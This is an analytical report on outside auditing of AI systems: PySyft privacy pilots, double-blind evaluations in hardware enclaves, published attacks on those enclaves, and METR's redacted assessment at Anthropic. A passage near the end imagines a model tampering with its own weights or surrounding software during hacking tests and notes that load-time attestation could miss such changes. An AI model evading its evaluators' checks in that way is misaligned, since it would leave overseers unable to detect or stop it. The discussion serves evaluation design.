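| Input privacy | People can process information without seeing it | The data stayed on the platform's server |
| Output privacy | Nobody can work back from an answer to the private data | Random noise and a limit on queries |
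| Input verification | The recipient can check where the data came from | The platform's word |
| Output verification | The recipient can check that the agreed computation ran | Mostly the platform's word |
| Flow governance | Everyone with a stake can hold the others to the agreed use | The platform's veto |

The pilot protected privacy well but provided little verification. That may have been reasonable for a first attempt with companies that had volunteered, but it protected the researchers less than it protected the platforms.

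### From fake data to a released answer

The software is a free Python library called PySyft. OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)* sets out its simplest version, in which a company opens a fixed dataset to an outside auditor. The procedure goes like this:

1. The company starts a PySyft server on its own infrastructure and loads the real dataset. It also publishes mock data, a table with the same size, columns and data types but invented values.
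2. The researcher opens an account, downloads the mock data and writes an analysis in ordinary Python.
3. The researcher packages the analysis as a function tied to one dataset and submits it with a description of the project.
4. The company's staff read the code and try it on the mock data. They may ask for changes.
5. If they approve, the function runs on the real data and the researcher downloads the answer.

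American government statisticians have long run a similar process by hand. A researcher with special sworn status brings no electronics into a secure building, writes an analysis there and leaves without the results. An employee then reviews the project, runs the code and sends the researcher the results. With PySyft, the researcher doesn't have to travel and the reviewer can work at another time, but the project still needs a reviewer.

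Mock data lets researchers catch many errors before they involve the company, but not errors caused by oddities in the real table that nobody thought to imitate, such as missing values or a tag with two meanings. Some conversation with the company's engineers is therefore hard to avoid, as the Global Partnership researchers had expected.

OpenMined's tutorial uses a log of text written by GPT-2, which an auditor wants to check for toxic language. On the company's side, approval comes down to two lines:

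```python
real_result = request.code.unsafe_function(data=asset.data)
request.accept_by_depositing_result(real_result)
```

The first line runs the auditor's function on the real data, and the second passes the result to the auditor. The company can look at the result before running the second line. A company that follows the tutorial could therefore refuse a request because the result was embarrassing, and blame the code. The Global Partnership researchers had proposed publicly registering the question and method of their own study in advance. This partial remedy would at least make an unexplained refusal visible.

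### Noise and the privacy budget

Keeping a dataset on the server does not by itself protect the people in it. Suppose a researcher asks how many users watched a certain video, then how many users other than Anna watched it. If the answers are 812 and 811, Anna watched it. A reviewer might catch this pair of questions, but two analyses that look unrelated can allow the same subtraction.

Differential privacy deals with this by adding random noise to every answer. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ only in one person's data. A randomised procedure $M$ is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible answers $A$,

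$$\Pr[M(D) \in A] \le e^{\varepsilon} \, \Pr[M(D') \in A]$$

A small $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) means strong protection. With $\varepsilon = 1$, adding or removing Anna can change the probability of any answer by a factor of at most $e$, about 2.7, so no answer is strong evidence that she is in the data.

How much noise this takes depends on the sensitivity $\Delta$ of the question, the most that one person can change the true answer. For a count in which each person appears once, $\Delta = 1$. The usual method draws noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides. Its scale is $b = \Delta / \varepsilon$ and its standard deviation is

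$$\sigma = \sqrt{2}\, \frac{\Delta}{\varepsilon}$$

With $\Delta = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, the standard deviation is about 1.4, and 95% of answers fall within 3 of the true count. The two answers about the video might be 810.9 and 812.3, so a researcher comparing them would learn almost nothing about Anna.

A researcher could try to remove the noise by asking again. The average of 100 answers with fresh noise has a standard deviation of only 0.14, so rounding it would nearly always give the exact count. This is why the data owner sets a privacy budget. In the simplest form of accounting the epsilons of successive questions add up, and the server stops answering when the total reaches the budget. With a total budget of 1 divided equally, the noise in each count grows in proportion to the number of questions:

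| Number of counts | Epsilon for each | Standard deviation of the noise in each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 14 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 141 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 1,414 |

Averaging no longer helps. Someone who uses the whole budget to ask one question 100 times gets an average that is off by about 14, ten times the error from asking once. Other ways of accounting for many questions use less of the budget, but all have a limit.

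The noise hardly matters for large groups, since an error of 141 in a count of one million is about 0.014%. But if only 50 people saw a post, the same error makes the count useless. Terrorist content is rare on large platforms because they remove it when they find it, so the protection reduces accuracy most for the kind of question that led to the project.

The amount of noise needed also depends on what counts as one person's data. In LinkedIn's dataset each row recorded one session, so someone who uses the site every day has many rows. If one user can account for up to 100 rows, hiding that user takes 100 times as much noise as hiding a single row. An owner can limit how many rows per user enter the count, but the count then ignores some real activity. Budgets also add up across researchers. If four researchers with a budget of 1 each pool their answers, the guarantee for the users weakens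 to $\varepsilon = 4$, or a factor of about 55.

### What the researchers found

LinkedIn's dataset had about 70 million rows on public posts, each giving the top-ranked post in a user's feed for one session. According to OpenDP, a project that makes differential-privacy software, LinkedIn required researchers to use the OpenDP library, and LinkedIn's data managers set each researcher's privacy budget. The first researcher collected basic statistics from both platforms, and the other three built on them.

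One study examined how LinkedIn's algorithm distributed job postings across industries. Another compared how evenly LinkedIn and Dailymotion spread recommendations. OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing* reports that LinkedIn's algorithm spread content more evenly, while on Dailymotion the top 10% of videos received 75% of recommendations.

That comparison is rough because LinkedIn's rows covered only the first post in each session, while Dailymotion's data measured how strongly the algorithm recommended each video. People also use a professional network and a video site differently. A concentration of 75% might result from how the algorithm recommends videos or from a few videos being much more popular than the rest.

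According to Beers and Toner, the main Dailymotion study used a dataset that linked each video's ID, title and tags to its level of "recommendedness". The researchers proposed to test whether Dailymotion's algorithms favoured sexually suggestive videos, and sent the company their code with an explanation. Dailymotion reviewed the proposal and let the code run. The researchers found that the algorithms did not disproportionately amplify highly suggestive videos.

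Neither platform's study dealt with terrorism. Stored records could help researchers study it, because they may show who saw extremist posts that the platform identified and deleted only later. But records alone can't show that an algorithm changed anyone's behaviour. To test that, the researchers would have needed to give two groups of users different feeds, as in Twitter's earlier study, and the pilot offered no way to do this.

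The project was planned to last nine months, but its first phase ended on 11 November 2023, nearly 14 months after the announcement. PySyft was still not ready for private data without OpenMined's help. The planned budget comes to $375,000 per researcher, although much of the work went into software that others can reuse. On its page about the pilot, the UK government says it demonstrated that the technology can reduce the cost of outside access, but does not compare costs. Beers and Toner say that the arrangement spared both sides an extensive legal review, which would be a real saving if it also did so at a less willing company.

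Most of this evidence comes from people close to the project. Jack Bandy and Dave Buckley, who wrote the technical report on the pilot with two others, also helped write OpenMined's articles about its software.

### Records of use and access to a model

The UK government page concludes that privacy, security and intellectual property "are no longer legitimate barriers to external oversight of AI systems". A pilot with two willing companies and four researchers is weak evidence for so broad a claim. The pilot showed that outsiders can get useful statistics from a private table without seeing it. The researchers did not examine the recommenders themselves, and couldn't give one a new input, change its activations or test it on an invented user.

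OpenMined considers a record of real use better evidence than test prompts because it shows what happened to people. The argument is persuasive for harms that are already common, such as a chatbot insulting its users, but less so for the dangers that evaluators of advanced models look for, such as help with a biological weapon. The record would look reassuring if nobody had asked for that help yet, or if a filter had blocked every attempt.

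A PySyft server could hold a language model instead of a table. Differential privacy would then not protect the most valuable secret, the model's weights, because it only hides each person's contribution to a dataset. It doesn't hide a company's business secrets either. Dailymotion's 75% figure is commercially interesting, and the noise that conceals any one viewer leaves it almost unchanged. Preventing theft of a model would have to depend on the reviewer or on a download limit like the one Bau proposed for NDIF.

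Reviewers would struggle with the volume. At five minutes each, the 700 or so requests that eDIF received on its busiest day would take 58 hours to read. A company could use PySyft's automatic approval for standard types of experiment, but someone would still have to decide which types are safe.

The answers to the five questions show that the platforms had nearly all the control. Each platform ran the machine. The researcher could propose almost any analysis in Python, but saw only invented data and approved results. To protect users and the company, the data stayed in place, staff read the code, and noise was added to the results. The researcher had no comparable protection, and the platform could read their question and method in full.

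OpenMined acknowledges that in its simplest setup, the auditor has to trust that the company hasn't faked or swapped the data. Its more elaborate setups are meant to add verification. The Global Partnership's proposal to place outside researchers inside the company would have been a cruder check, though perhaps a more practical one at the time.

The platform could end access by declining the next request, without breaking any promise. Twitter's case also shows how little researchers can rely on a company's earlier enthusiasm after a change of owner. Beers and Toner concluded that the law may have to compel companies to accept important research they would rather refuse.

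### After the first phase

The 2022 announcement outlined further phases in which more platforms would join and OpenMined would move towards a system ready for routine use. In 2025, the Paris Peace Forum's *A Technical Solution for Algo-Transparency* still described a global research network as something the participants "would like" to build. The Christchurch Call had meanwhile found another technical partner in ROOST, a consortium founded by Google, OpenAI, Roblox and Discord. They are working on free tools that platforms use to find and review extremist content, which do not expand outside access.

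The software outlasted the initiative's plans. OpenMined started a trial with Reddit in 2024 to give researchers access to its data, and worked with EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, on running custom safety evaluations against non-public language-model assets. It also put PySyft inside a secure enclave so a company could run an evaluator's test on its model without reading the test questions. OpenMined's *The missing layer for collective intelligence* now presents the software, under the name Syft, as a "federated AI network".

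## Evaluations in secure enclaves, 2024 and 2026

OpenMined has twice tried to run a double-blind evaluation, in which the evaluator can't see the model's weights and the developer can't see the questions. Both attempts used secure enclaves, whose memory the hardware encrypts. The first, in 2024, was a rehearsal with Anthropic and the UK's AISI on a public model and public data. The second, in 2026, used a Google model and unpublished questions. Google also ran the cloud and verified the enclave, so the evaluators still had to trust Google more than the technology should require.

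### Keys and encrypted memory

A cloud customer normally has to trust the cloud company not to read the data on its machines, and not to run a different program from the one the customer asked for and return false results. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), which is also the technical report on the Google test, describes how enclaves deal with both problems.

The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives two keys from them: a private key, which it uses to sign messages, and a public key, which anyone can use to check the signatures. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for each chip's public key. A valid signature proves that a message came from a genuine chip, as long as the secret numbers have stayed inside it and the manufacturer has kept its own signing keys secure.

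Another key encrypts everything an enclave holds in memory. The chip creates this key when the enclave starts and destroys it when the enclave stops. Software inside the enclave encrypts whatever goes to disk. An engineer who removed a memory module or a hard disk would find only scrambled data.

A cloud enclave is usually a virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a physical server with others. The hypervisor, the program that manages the virtual machines, can start and stop a protected one but can't read its memory. Intel's version is called TDX, and AMD's is called SEV-SNP. Running a large language model in an enclave also requires a protected GPU, and Nvidia's H100 was the first.

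In principle, the cloud company and the chip manufacturer would have to work together to break the protection. A customer who thinks this unlikely can put secrets on somebody else's computer.

### The signed report

Encrypted memory does not protect secrets if the program inside sends them to someone else, or if an administrator can log in and change the program. The customer therefore needs to know exactly which software the enclave is running. Attestation provides this information in a signed report.

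The report relies on a hash function $H$, which turns a file of any size into a short number. Changing one bit of the file gives a completely different number, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same one. As the enclave starts, each layer of software hashes the next before passing control to it, from the firmware through the operating system to the application. A common way to combine the hashes of layers $L_1, \dots, L_n$ is

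$$m_i = H\big(m_{i-1} \,\|\, H(L_i)\big)$$

where $m_0$ is a fixed starting value and $\|$ means joining two numbers end to end. The final value $m_n$, called the measurement, depends on every layer and on their order. The chip then signs a report that contains the measurement and two other numbers:

$$s = \mathrm{Sign}_k(m_n,\; r,\; K_E)$$

Here $k$ is the signing key, and $r$ is a random number that the customer has just sent, which stops a dishonest host from reusing an old report. $K_E$ is a public key that the enclave generated when it started, and only the enclave has the matching private key. The customer checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, checks $r$, and compares $m_n$ with the expected value. If all three checks pass, the customer uses $K_E$ to open an encrypted connection and sends the secrets.

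The measurement identifies the software but does not show what it does. To learn that, someone has to read the source code and confirm that it produces the same measurement. Compiling the same source twice often gives slightly different files, for instance because of timestamps. A reproducible build removes these differences, so everyone who compiles the source gets identical files and the same hash. A single honest person who rebuilds the software and gets a different hash can then expose a substitution.

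Outsiders can't rebuild the lowest layers, such as the processor's firmware, because the manufacturers keep the source code secret. Trask and colleagues argued that this requires little extra trust, since the customer already relies on the same manufacturer's signature. The firmware is also the same for every customer, so a cloud company can't target one customer with a special version. Because the signing key depends on the firmware version, customers can reject a machine running outdated firmware.

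### Hiding code as well as data

An enclave protects a customer from the cloud company. In a double-blind evaluation, two customers also need protection from each other. The textbook example is the millionaires' problem, in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. They can agree on a short program that takes two numbers, outputs who has more and erases everything. Each millionaire checks the enclave's report confirming that it is running this program, then sends a balance.

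This works because both of them can read the whole program. But an AI developer may not want to show the code that runs its model, since the code reveals the model's design, and an evaluator may want to hide how it scores the answers. Trask and colleagues proposed an allow-list to solve this. Code for a neural network mostly calls functions from public libraries such as PyTorch, which add arrays, multiply them and so on. The developer's secret is how it combines these functions, so it can hide part of the code as long as that part calls only functions on an agreed list, none of which can send data over a network. A program called syft-restrict checks this. Hidden evaluation code must follow a similar rule, but its list also excludes functions that could leak the developer's secrets.

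The list closes the direct ways out of the enclave, but hidden code might still smuggle data out in the result. A table of 10,000 scores at four bytes each is 40 KB, which is far too small to hold the weights of a large model but large enough for about 400 test questions of 100 characters each. The simplest remedy is to give the result only to the evaluator, and PySyft lets the two sides agree on who receives it.

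### The 2024 rehearsal

Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues described the pilot with Anthropic and AISI in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. The pilot used GPT-2 in place of Anthropic's closed models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, in place of AISI's confidential tests.

Each organisation ran a PySyft server with its own asset and a mock version of it. The enclave was on Microsoft's Azure cloud and combined AMD's SEV-SNP with an Nvidia H100. Microsoft and Nvidia ran the services that checked the signed reports. A researcher wrote the test using the mock versions and submitted it for approval, much as in the Christchurch Call pilot. This time, two owners had to approve the same code.

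The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on one call. Moving the model and data into the enclave, running the test and delivering the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, or about 4%. The participants spent the rest writing the test together and approving it. Trask and colleagues concluded that future work should look for ways to shorten the human part.

The researchers are probably right that people will be the bottleneck, but the 4% figure is not much evidence for it. GPT-2 needs almost no computing time to process five rows, while a real evaluation can run for hours. People would also read the code more carefully if they had real secrets to lose. The 28 minutes don't include the time each organisation needed to approve the pilot, which the researchers had planned to assess but published no figure for.

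Participants found the process too technical and wanted something as simple as the padlock a web browser shows for a secure connection. The researcher could also see the model's full architecture. This did no harm with GPT-2, but few developers would accept it for a closed model.

### Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 2026

On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced what it called the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, "frontier class" model in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). "Frontier class" is a generous label for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model that Google had released the year before. But the model was closed and the questions were secret, so both sides had confidential material to protect.

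The first of the two evaluators was the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, followed by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

AVERI took its questions from a reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. No model had ever processed these questions, which covered chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Suppliers had written them under non-disclosure agreements, and few people even in MLCommons' working groups had seen them. AVERI encrypted the questions, decrypted the model's answers and had its own staff judge them. The Singapore institute used a private set of prompts designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

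The enclave was a single virtual machine in Confidential Space, a Google Cloud service. It had an Intel processor with TDX and one H100 GPU with 80 GB of memory. If Google stored the weights at two bytes each and kept them all on the GPU, the model must have had fewer than 40 billion weights.

The technical report sets out the procedure in seven steps:

1. The developer prepares the weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator prepares the questions and the evaluation code. They confirm that they want to work together.
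2. One of them rents a GPU enclave and starts it. This party can switch the enclave off but has no other special powers over it.
3. Both ask the enclave for a signed report on its software and check it.
4. If their code has to fit together closely, they can exchange mock versions of the model or the questions.
5. Each side uploads its real asset and its code, with parts blacked out if necessary.
6. Each side reads the other's code, along with confirmation that the hidden parts call only listed functions, and approves or rejects it.
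7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the code and sends the result to whoever the two sides have chosen.

Neither evaluator saw the weights, and Google saw neither the prompts nor the answers, according to OpenMined.

### Where the evaluators had to trust Google

The Gemini test fell short of this design in three respects, all of which Trask and colleagues disclosed.

| What the design requires | What happened in the Gemini test |
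|---|---|
| Hidden code calls only functions on the agreed list | Nobody could inspect all of Google's code or check all of it against the list |
| Anyone can rebuild the software and get the same measurement | Outsiders can't rebuild the guest operating system exactly |
| Participants don't need a central service to verify the enclave | Google's services signed and verified the attestation report |

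Google's software for running Gemini uses proprietary functions, and replacing them all with open-source ones was too much work for the project. Google told AVERI this, and AVERI accepted it. The guest operating system, which runs inside the virtual machine, is open source, and outsiders have validated the way Google builds it. Google also publishes the expected measurements. But each build takes private signing keys as an input, so nobody else can reproduce it.

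These gaps are worse in combination because at each step the evaluator relies on Google, the company it is hiding the questions from. Google's code has to read every question to answer it. If nobody can inspect that code fully, the evaluator depends on the surrounding software to keep the code off the network. Google builds that software, and the evaluator can't rebuild it to check. The attestation report should at least prove that the software is the published version, but the evaluator has to rely on Google's services to authenticate the report.

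Google both owned the model under test and ran the cloud, which weakens the usual argument for enclaves that the cloud company has no reason to conspire against its customer. The 2024 rehearsal separated these roles better, although it did not use real secrets. Anthropic supplied the model, Microsoft ran the cloud, and Microsoft and Nvidia checked the reports.

Google seems unlikely to cheat to obtain a few safety questions, because being discovered would damage its cloud business, which sells the same protection to banks and hospitals. An accident is more plausible. For example, an ordinary logging system might store the questions, which could later end up in training data. The enclave protects well against such accidents because ordinary logging tools outside it can't read its memory. So the test gave much better protection against carelessness at Google than against deliberate cheating.

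Hiding the weights from the evaluators was the easier half of the double blind, since an ordinary API does that too. The enclave's main contribution was to hide the questions from Google. The weights never left Google's own data centres, so the test is little evidence that a developer would send its weights to an enclave on someone else's computers.

The technical report gives no benchmark scores, so readers can't tell whether the model did better or worse on the reserve questions than on published ones. That comparison could have shown whether earlier exposure had inflated its results. The report also puts the slowdown in computing at under 5%, but takes that figure from a 2023 Nvidia blog post. All of the authors come from organisations that took part, and there was apparently no outside reviewer. The first author, Andrew Trask, is affiliated with both OpenMined and Google.

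### Attacks on the hardware

An enclave protects secrets only if the machine's operator can't get at the memory or the chip's keys. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups showed that someone with physical access to a server can sometimes get at them.

Most of these attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its socket. In 2025, researchers at KU Leuven built one for less than 50 euros for an attack they called Battering RAM, which worked on DDR4, an older type of memory. TEE.fail, which researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University published that October, works on the newer DDR5. Schneier noted in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) that it takes about three minutes but also requires control of the operating system. SecurityWeek reported that an attacker can steal attestation keys and use them to undermine Nvidia's GPU protection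 as well. An AI program could then run unprotected while its owner believed it was in an enclave.

Both attacks exploit deterministic encryption, according to *TEE Anchor* (2026), a paper on defences. While the key stays the same, the same data at the same memory address always produces the same scrambled result. An observer can therefore see when a value returns and may eventually work out what it is. Fixing this requires changing the encryption hardware inside the processor.

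In September 2026, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues showed in *DDRop* how to exploit another weakness. The processor can decrypt what it reads from memory but can't check whether the data is current. When the interposer discards new data on its way to memory, the processor keeps using the old data. The parts cost $159, and installation takes minutes. On Intel's TDX, which the Gemini test used, the researchers could read a protected machine's memory and make a malicious machine pass attestation as a trusted one. They demonstrated the memory reading only in TDX's default mode, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), but the attestation forgery also works in a stricter mode. One member of the team works at Google.

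The manufacturers mostly regard such attacks as outside what they promise to prevent. Intel repeated in its security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) that physical attacks of this kind are out of scope. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD gave the same reason for planning no fix. In December 2025, however, AMD announced fixes for another flaw that required physical access, in *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*. Nvidia acknowledged the TEE.fail findings and was preparing a statement, according to Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves*.

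The manufacturers have a reasonable case, since *TEE Anchor* points out that tightly guarded data centres are harder to attack because somebody has to install the device. That helps a bank that worries about hackers, and it helps Google, whose weights stayed behind its own guards. It doesn't protect AVERI, because the guards work for Google. De Meulemeester and colleagues wrote that an attack could come through technicians with access to the racks, tampering during delivery or orders from a government.

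Other attacks need only software. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) described two on AMD's SEV-SNP, the technology used in the 2024 rehearsal. Mior lets a host that controls the hypervisor and the server's start-up firmware read protected memory and fake the attestation report. It worked in all 1,000 attempts on one recent processor. AMD listed updated firmware for it dated 12 August, three months before publication, and planned to give server makers a further update in December.

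Intel similarly released updates in August 2026 for high-severity flaws in TDX, listed in its advisory (Intel, 2026). Researchers had also found that a malicious host could infer secrets from cache use and timing. Intel replied in *TDXRay* (2026) that careful programming inside the enclave can prevent this, which leaves the problem to its customers. For a language model, the developer has to write the code with such attacks in mind, and an evaluator can't check code that the developer has hidden.

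Updates help only if a customer can tell whether a machine has them. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reported that software alone could extract the root secret from AMD's older "Milan" server processors. Anyone with that secret can derive the signing key for any firmware version, so an outdated machine can pass as an updated one. On those chips, customers can no longer rely on the version check that Trask and colleagues described.

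The connection to the enclave is another weak point. Research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden found that an attacker could let a customer verify a genuine enclave and then divert the connection to a compromised machine. The team tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). The article names Meta's private processing for WhatsApp and a tool from Edgeless Systems, but not PySyft. PySyft also ties its connection to a key in the attestation report, so its makers would need to show that it resists the same attack.

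Enclaves are still useful despite these weaknesses. A developer who could otherwise read the questions in its own logs would have to deliberately break into the enclave's hardware or software. This is usually enough protection for a benchmark, because its makers can replace it. The risk is greater for developers, because a forged report could persuade them to send their weights to an attacker's machine, and they can't get stolen weights back.

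### Larger models, agents and internals

One H100 was enough for Flash-Lite. Llama 3.1 405B, at about 810 GB, would need at least eleven of these GPUs, and typical servers hold eight. The enclave would have to span multiple machines, with encrypted connections between them and an attestation report for each. Trask and colleagues named this as their next step. Encryption may not be enough, because the timing of messages between GPUs could reveal how a developer has divided up its model. The paper on the 2024 pilot had already called for research on this problem.

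Agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with tools such as a web browser or a command line, are harder to evaluate in an enclave. The allow-list works because hidden code can't use the network, but many agents need network access. An evaluator could upload a simulated network to the enclave with the questions, but the enclave would then have to run a large, complicated program that both sides have approved.

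Trask and colleagues speculated that attestation could help in tests of hacking ability. If a model tampered with its own weights or the software around it, they wrote, the measurement would no longer match and the enclave would stop. But the measurements they describe happen when software loads, so they can miss later changes, as in their own example of an administrator who logs in and changes the code after the chip has signed its report. To stop a misbehaving model, the enclave would have to keep measuring itself while the model runs, without the model being able to interfere.

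Both evaluators of Gemini had only black-box access. An enclave could in principle support research on activations and gradients, because the researcher's code runs next to the weights. But code that reads a particular layer usually has to refer to the model's structure, which the developer may want to hide. Both OpenMined teams suggested deferred execution as a solution, and the 2024 team proposed using NNsight, which would have to be changed to hide the names and sizes of the layers from users.

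Approval would also slow this kind of work. Interpretability researchers often choose each experiment after seeing the result of the last. At 28 minutes per experiment, they could run about 17 in an eight-hour day, with staff from both organisations on the call throughout. The two sides could instead approve a set of permitted operations once and limit how much data comes out, as Bau proposed for NDIF.

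### Model identity and the power to stop a test

Attestation identifies the software in the enclave, but the weights arrive separately as a secret file. An evaluator could confirm that the enclave ran the agreed program and still not know whether Google had loaded the Gemini model it sells. The technical report describes no check for this.

A fairly simple partial solution is for the enclave to compute a hash of the weights, $H(W)$, and include it in the signed result. Two evaluators could then confirm that they had tested the same weights without learning anything else about them. This would improve on the version labels that Bucknall and colleagues suggested, because evaluators wouldn't have to trust the developer to label its models truthfully. To show that customers get the model that was tested, Google would also have to serve them from enclaves that report the same hash. A copy converted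 for different chips would have a different hash even if it behaved almost identically.

An evaluator can also send harmless prompts to both the enclave and the public API and compare the answers. This would expose a crude swap. But filters and random sampling can make the same model answer differently, and a developer could make a substitute that differs only on dangerous questions.

The remaining answers to the five questions depend on who hosts the enclave, which was Microsoft in 2024 and Google in 2026. Either side can refuse to approve a test. Whoever rented the enclave can switch it off, and so can the cloud operator, because encryption doesn't prevent it from cutting the power. Google could therefore have ended access at any moment during the Gemini test, regardless of who had rented the machine. The enclave also shuts down after the test, so an evaluator who finds a mistake in the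 questions a week later has to ask for permission again.

A neutral host would solve some of these problems, because neither side would control the hardware and an independent body could verify the attestation reports. Both sides would still have to trust the American companies that make the chips, which rival states may be unwilling to do.

### The NIST agreement with OpenMined

In March 2026, five months before Google's announcement, the US government began its own work with OpenMined. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced in *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) that its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American counterpart of AISI, had signed a research agreement with the non-profit. The partners will use PySyft to study how to evaluate AI systems when the model, the data or the benchmark has to stay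 confidential.

The announcement doesn't name a developer or a model, and it gives CAISI no new right of access. Its only examples of what to measure are AI's effects on the workforce and productivity, which suggests that the first projects may involve companies' records of how people use AI more than the weights of advanced models. The work could still matter for enclaves, because NIST intends it to inform voluntary standards. A standard could require that outsiders be able to rebuild the software, that someone other than the developer verify the attestation, and that the signed result include a hash of the weights. The Gemini test would have failed the first two requirements, and its technical report doesn't mention a hash of the weights in the signed result.

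## METR inside Anthropic and OpenAI: access that rests on contract and reputation

In the summer and autumn of 2026, staff of METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying how fast the company's models were improving. METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models. Its staff questioned employees and read confidential material. Their job was to understand this information, so an enclave could not have kept it from them. Anthropic had to rely on an agreement and on METR's need to protect its reputation. METR had little more to rely on, since Anthropic held all the data and had the right to redact the report.

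### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR wanted to know whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. If models help build better models, progress could outpace safety work. Public benchmark scores give only part of the answer, because outsiders can't see how much computing power, staff time or help from AI went into each model.

METR's team, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, worked from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen staff interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They also read the private version of Anthropic's August Risk Report, in which the company assesses the dangers of its models.

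METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a multiple nearer 1.3 or 3.

The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. Since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or the company may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but called this very uncertain.

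*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares Anthropic's private Risk Report with the public one. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public.

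The difference is numerically small, but it matters for a safety policy that depends on thresholds. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An evaluator with only the public report would have had much less reason to think so.

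### What METR could publish

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's assessment, and METR had the right to disclose any redactions and say whether its findings depended significantly on the missing material. Anthropic left the highest-level conclusions about risk alone but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect secrets that might help its competitors move faster.

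METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Even this was difficult, because some redactions are hard to describe without revealing what they hide.

The redacted evidence doesn't seem to have narrowed METR's estimate much. Different ways of analysing the index gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR's final range was about 1.3 to 3. METR also noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure what to make of it. This uncertainty is a reason to let more people see the evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, lists among the main conclusions that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, and regrets that Anthropic redacted material on this point. With that material, other researchers might have found a bottleneck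 that METR missed.

Most people heard only the headline finding. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an Associated Press story, opened with the finding that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier.

The terms of METR's access changed during the autumn. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an older arrangement. They saw only the internal Risk Report, and Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

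Anthropic announced better terms on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR researchers would get company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams, according to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic gave up its veto over publication but could still demand redactions, only in narrow categories defined in advance, such as customer data, communications with lawyers and information about model architectures. METR could say publicly whether it thought a redaction was justified, as long as it didn't reveal the redacted information.

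These categories are narrower than "any non-public information", the standard for the November assessment. That work began two months before the announcement, which may explain the difference. Anthropic did not use its veto rights on a review of one document. It then removed most of the key evidence from a study of its research, though it had no veto over the conclusions. How much a developer redacts may depend more on what the evaluator has seen than on the clause's wording.

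### The usual terms

An access agreement typically starts with non-disclosure terms, which define what counts as confidential, who may see it and how long they must keep it secret. METR (2026) outlines how its staff follow such rules. METR sorts information into six levels, from public to internally siloed. Every non-public model gets an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", which staff use even when everyone in the conversation knows the developer. Only the researchers evaluating a model can see its answers. New employees practise responding to awkward questions in mock interviews.

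Some rules cover less obvious leaks. Staff shouldn't confirm that METR lacks access to a model, since a few such denials would reveal which models it does have. They are also warned about calendar entries on meeting-room screens and about betting on public prediction markets. Outside official communications, they should avoid sweeping claims, such as saying that no lab is close to some ability. These rules protect the developers, but they also prevent some of the best-informed people in the field from speaking freely about it.

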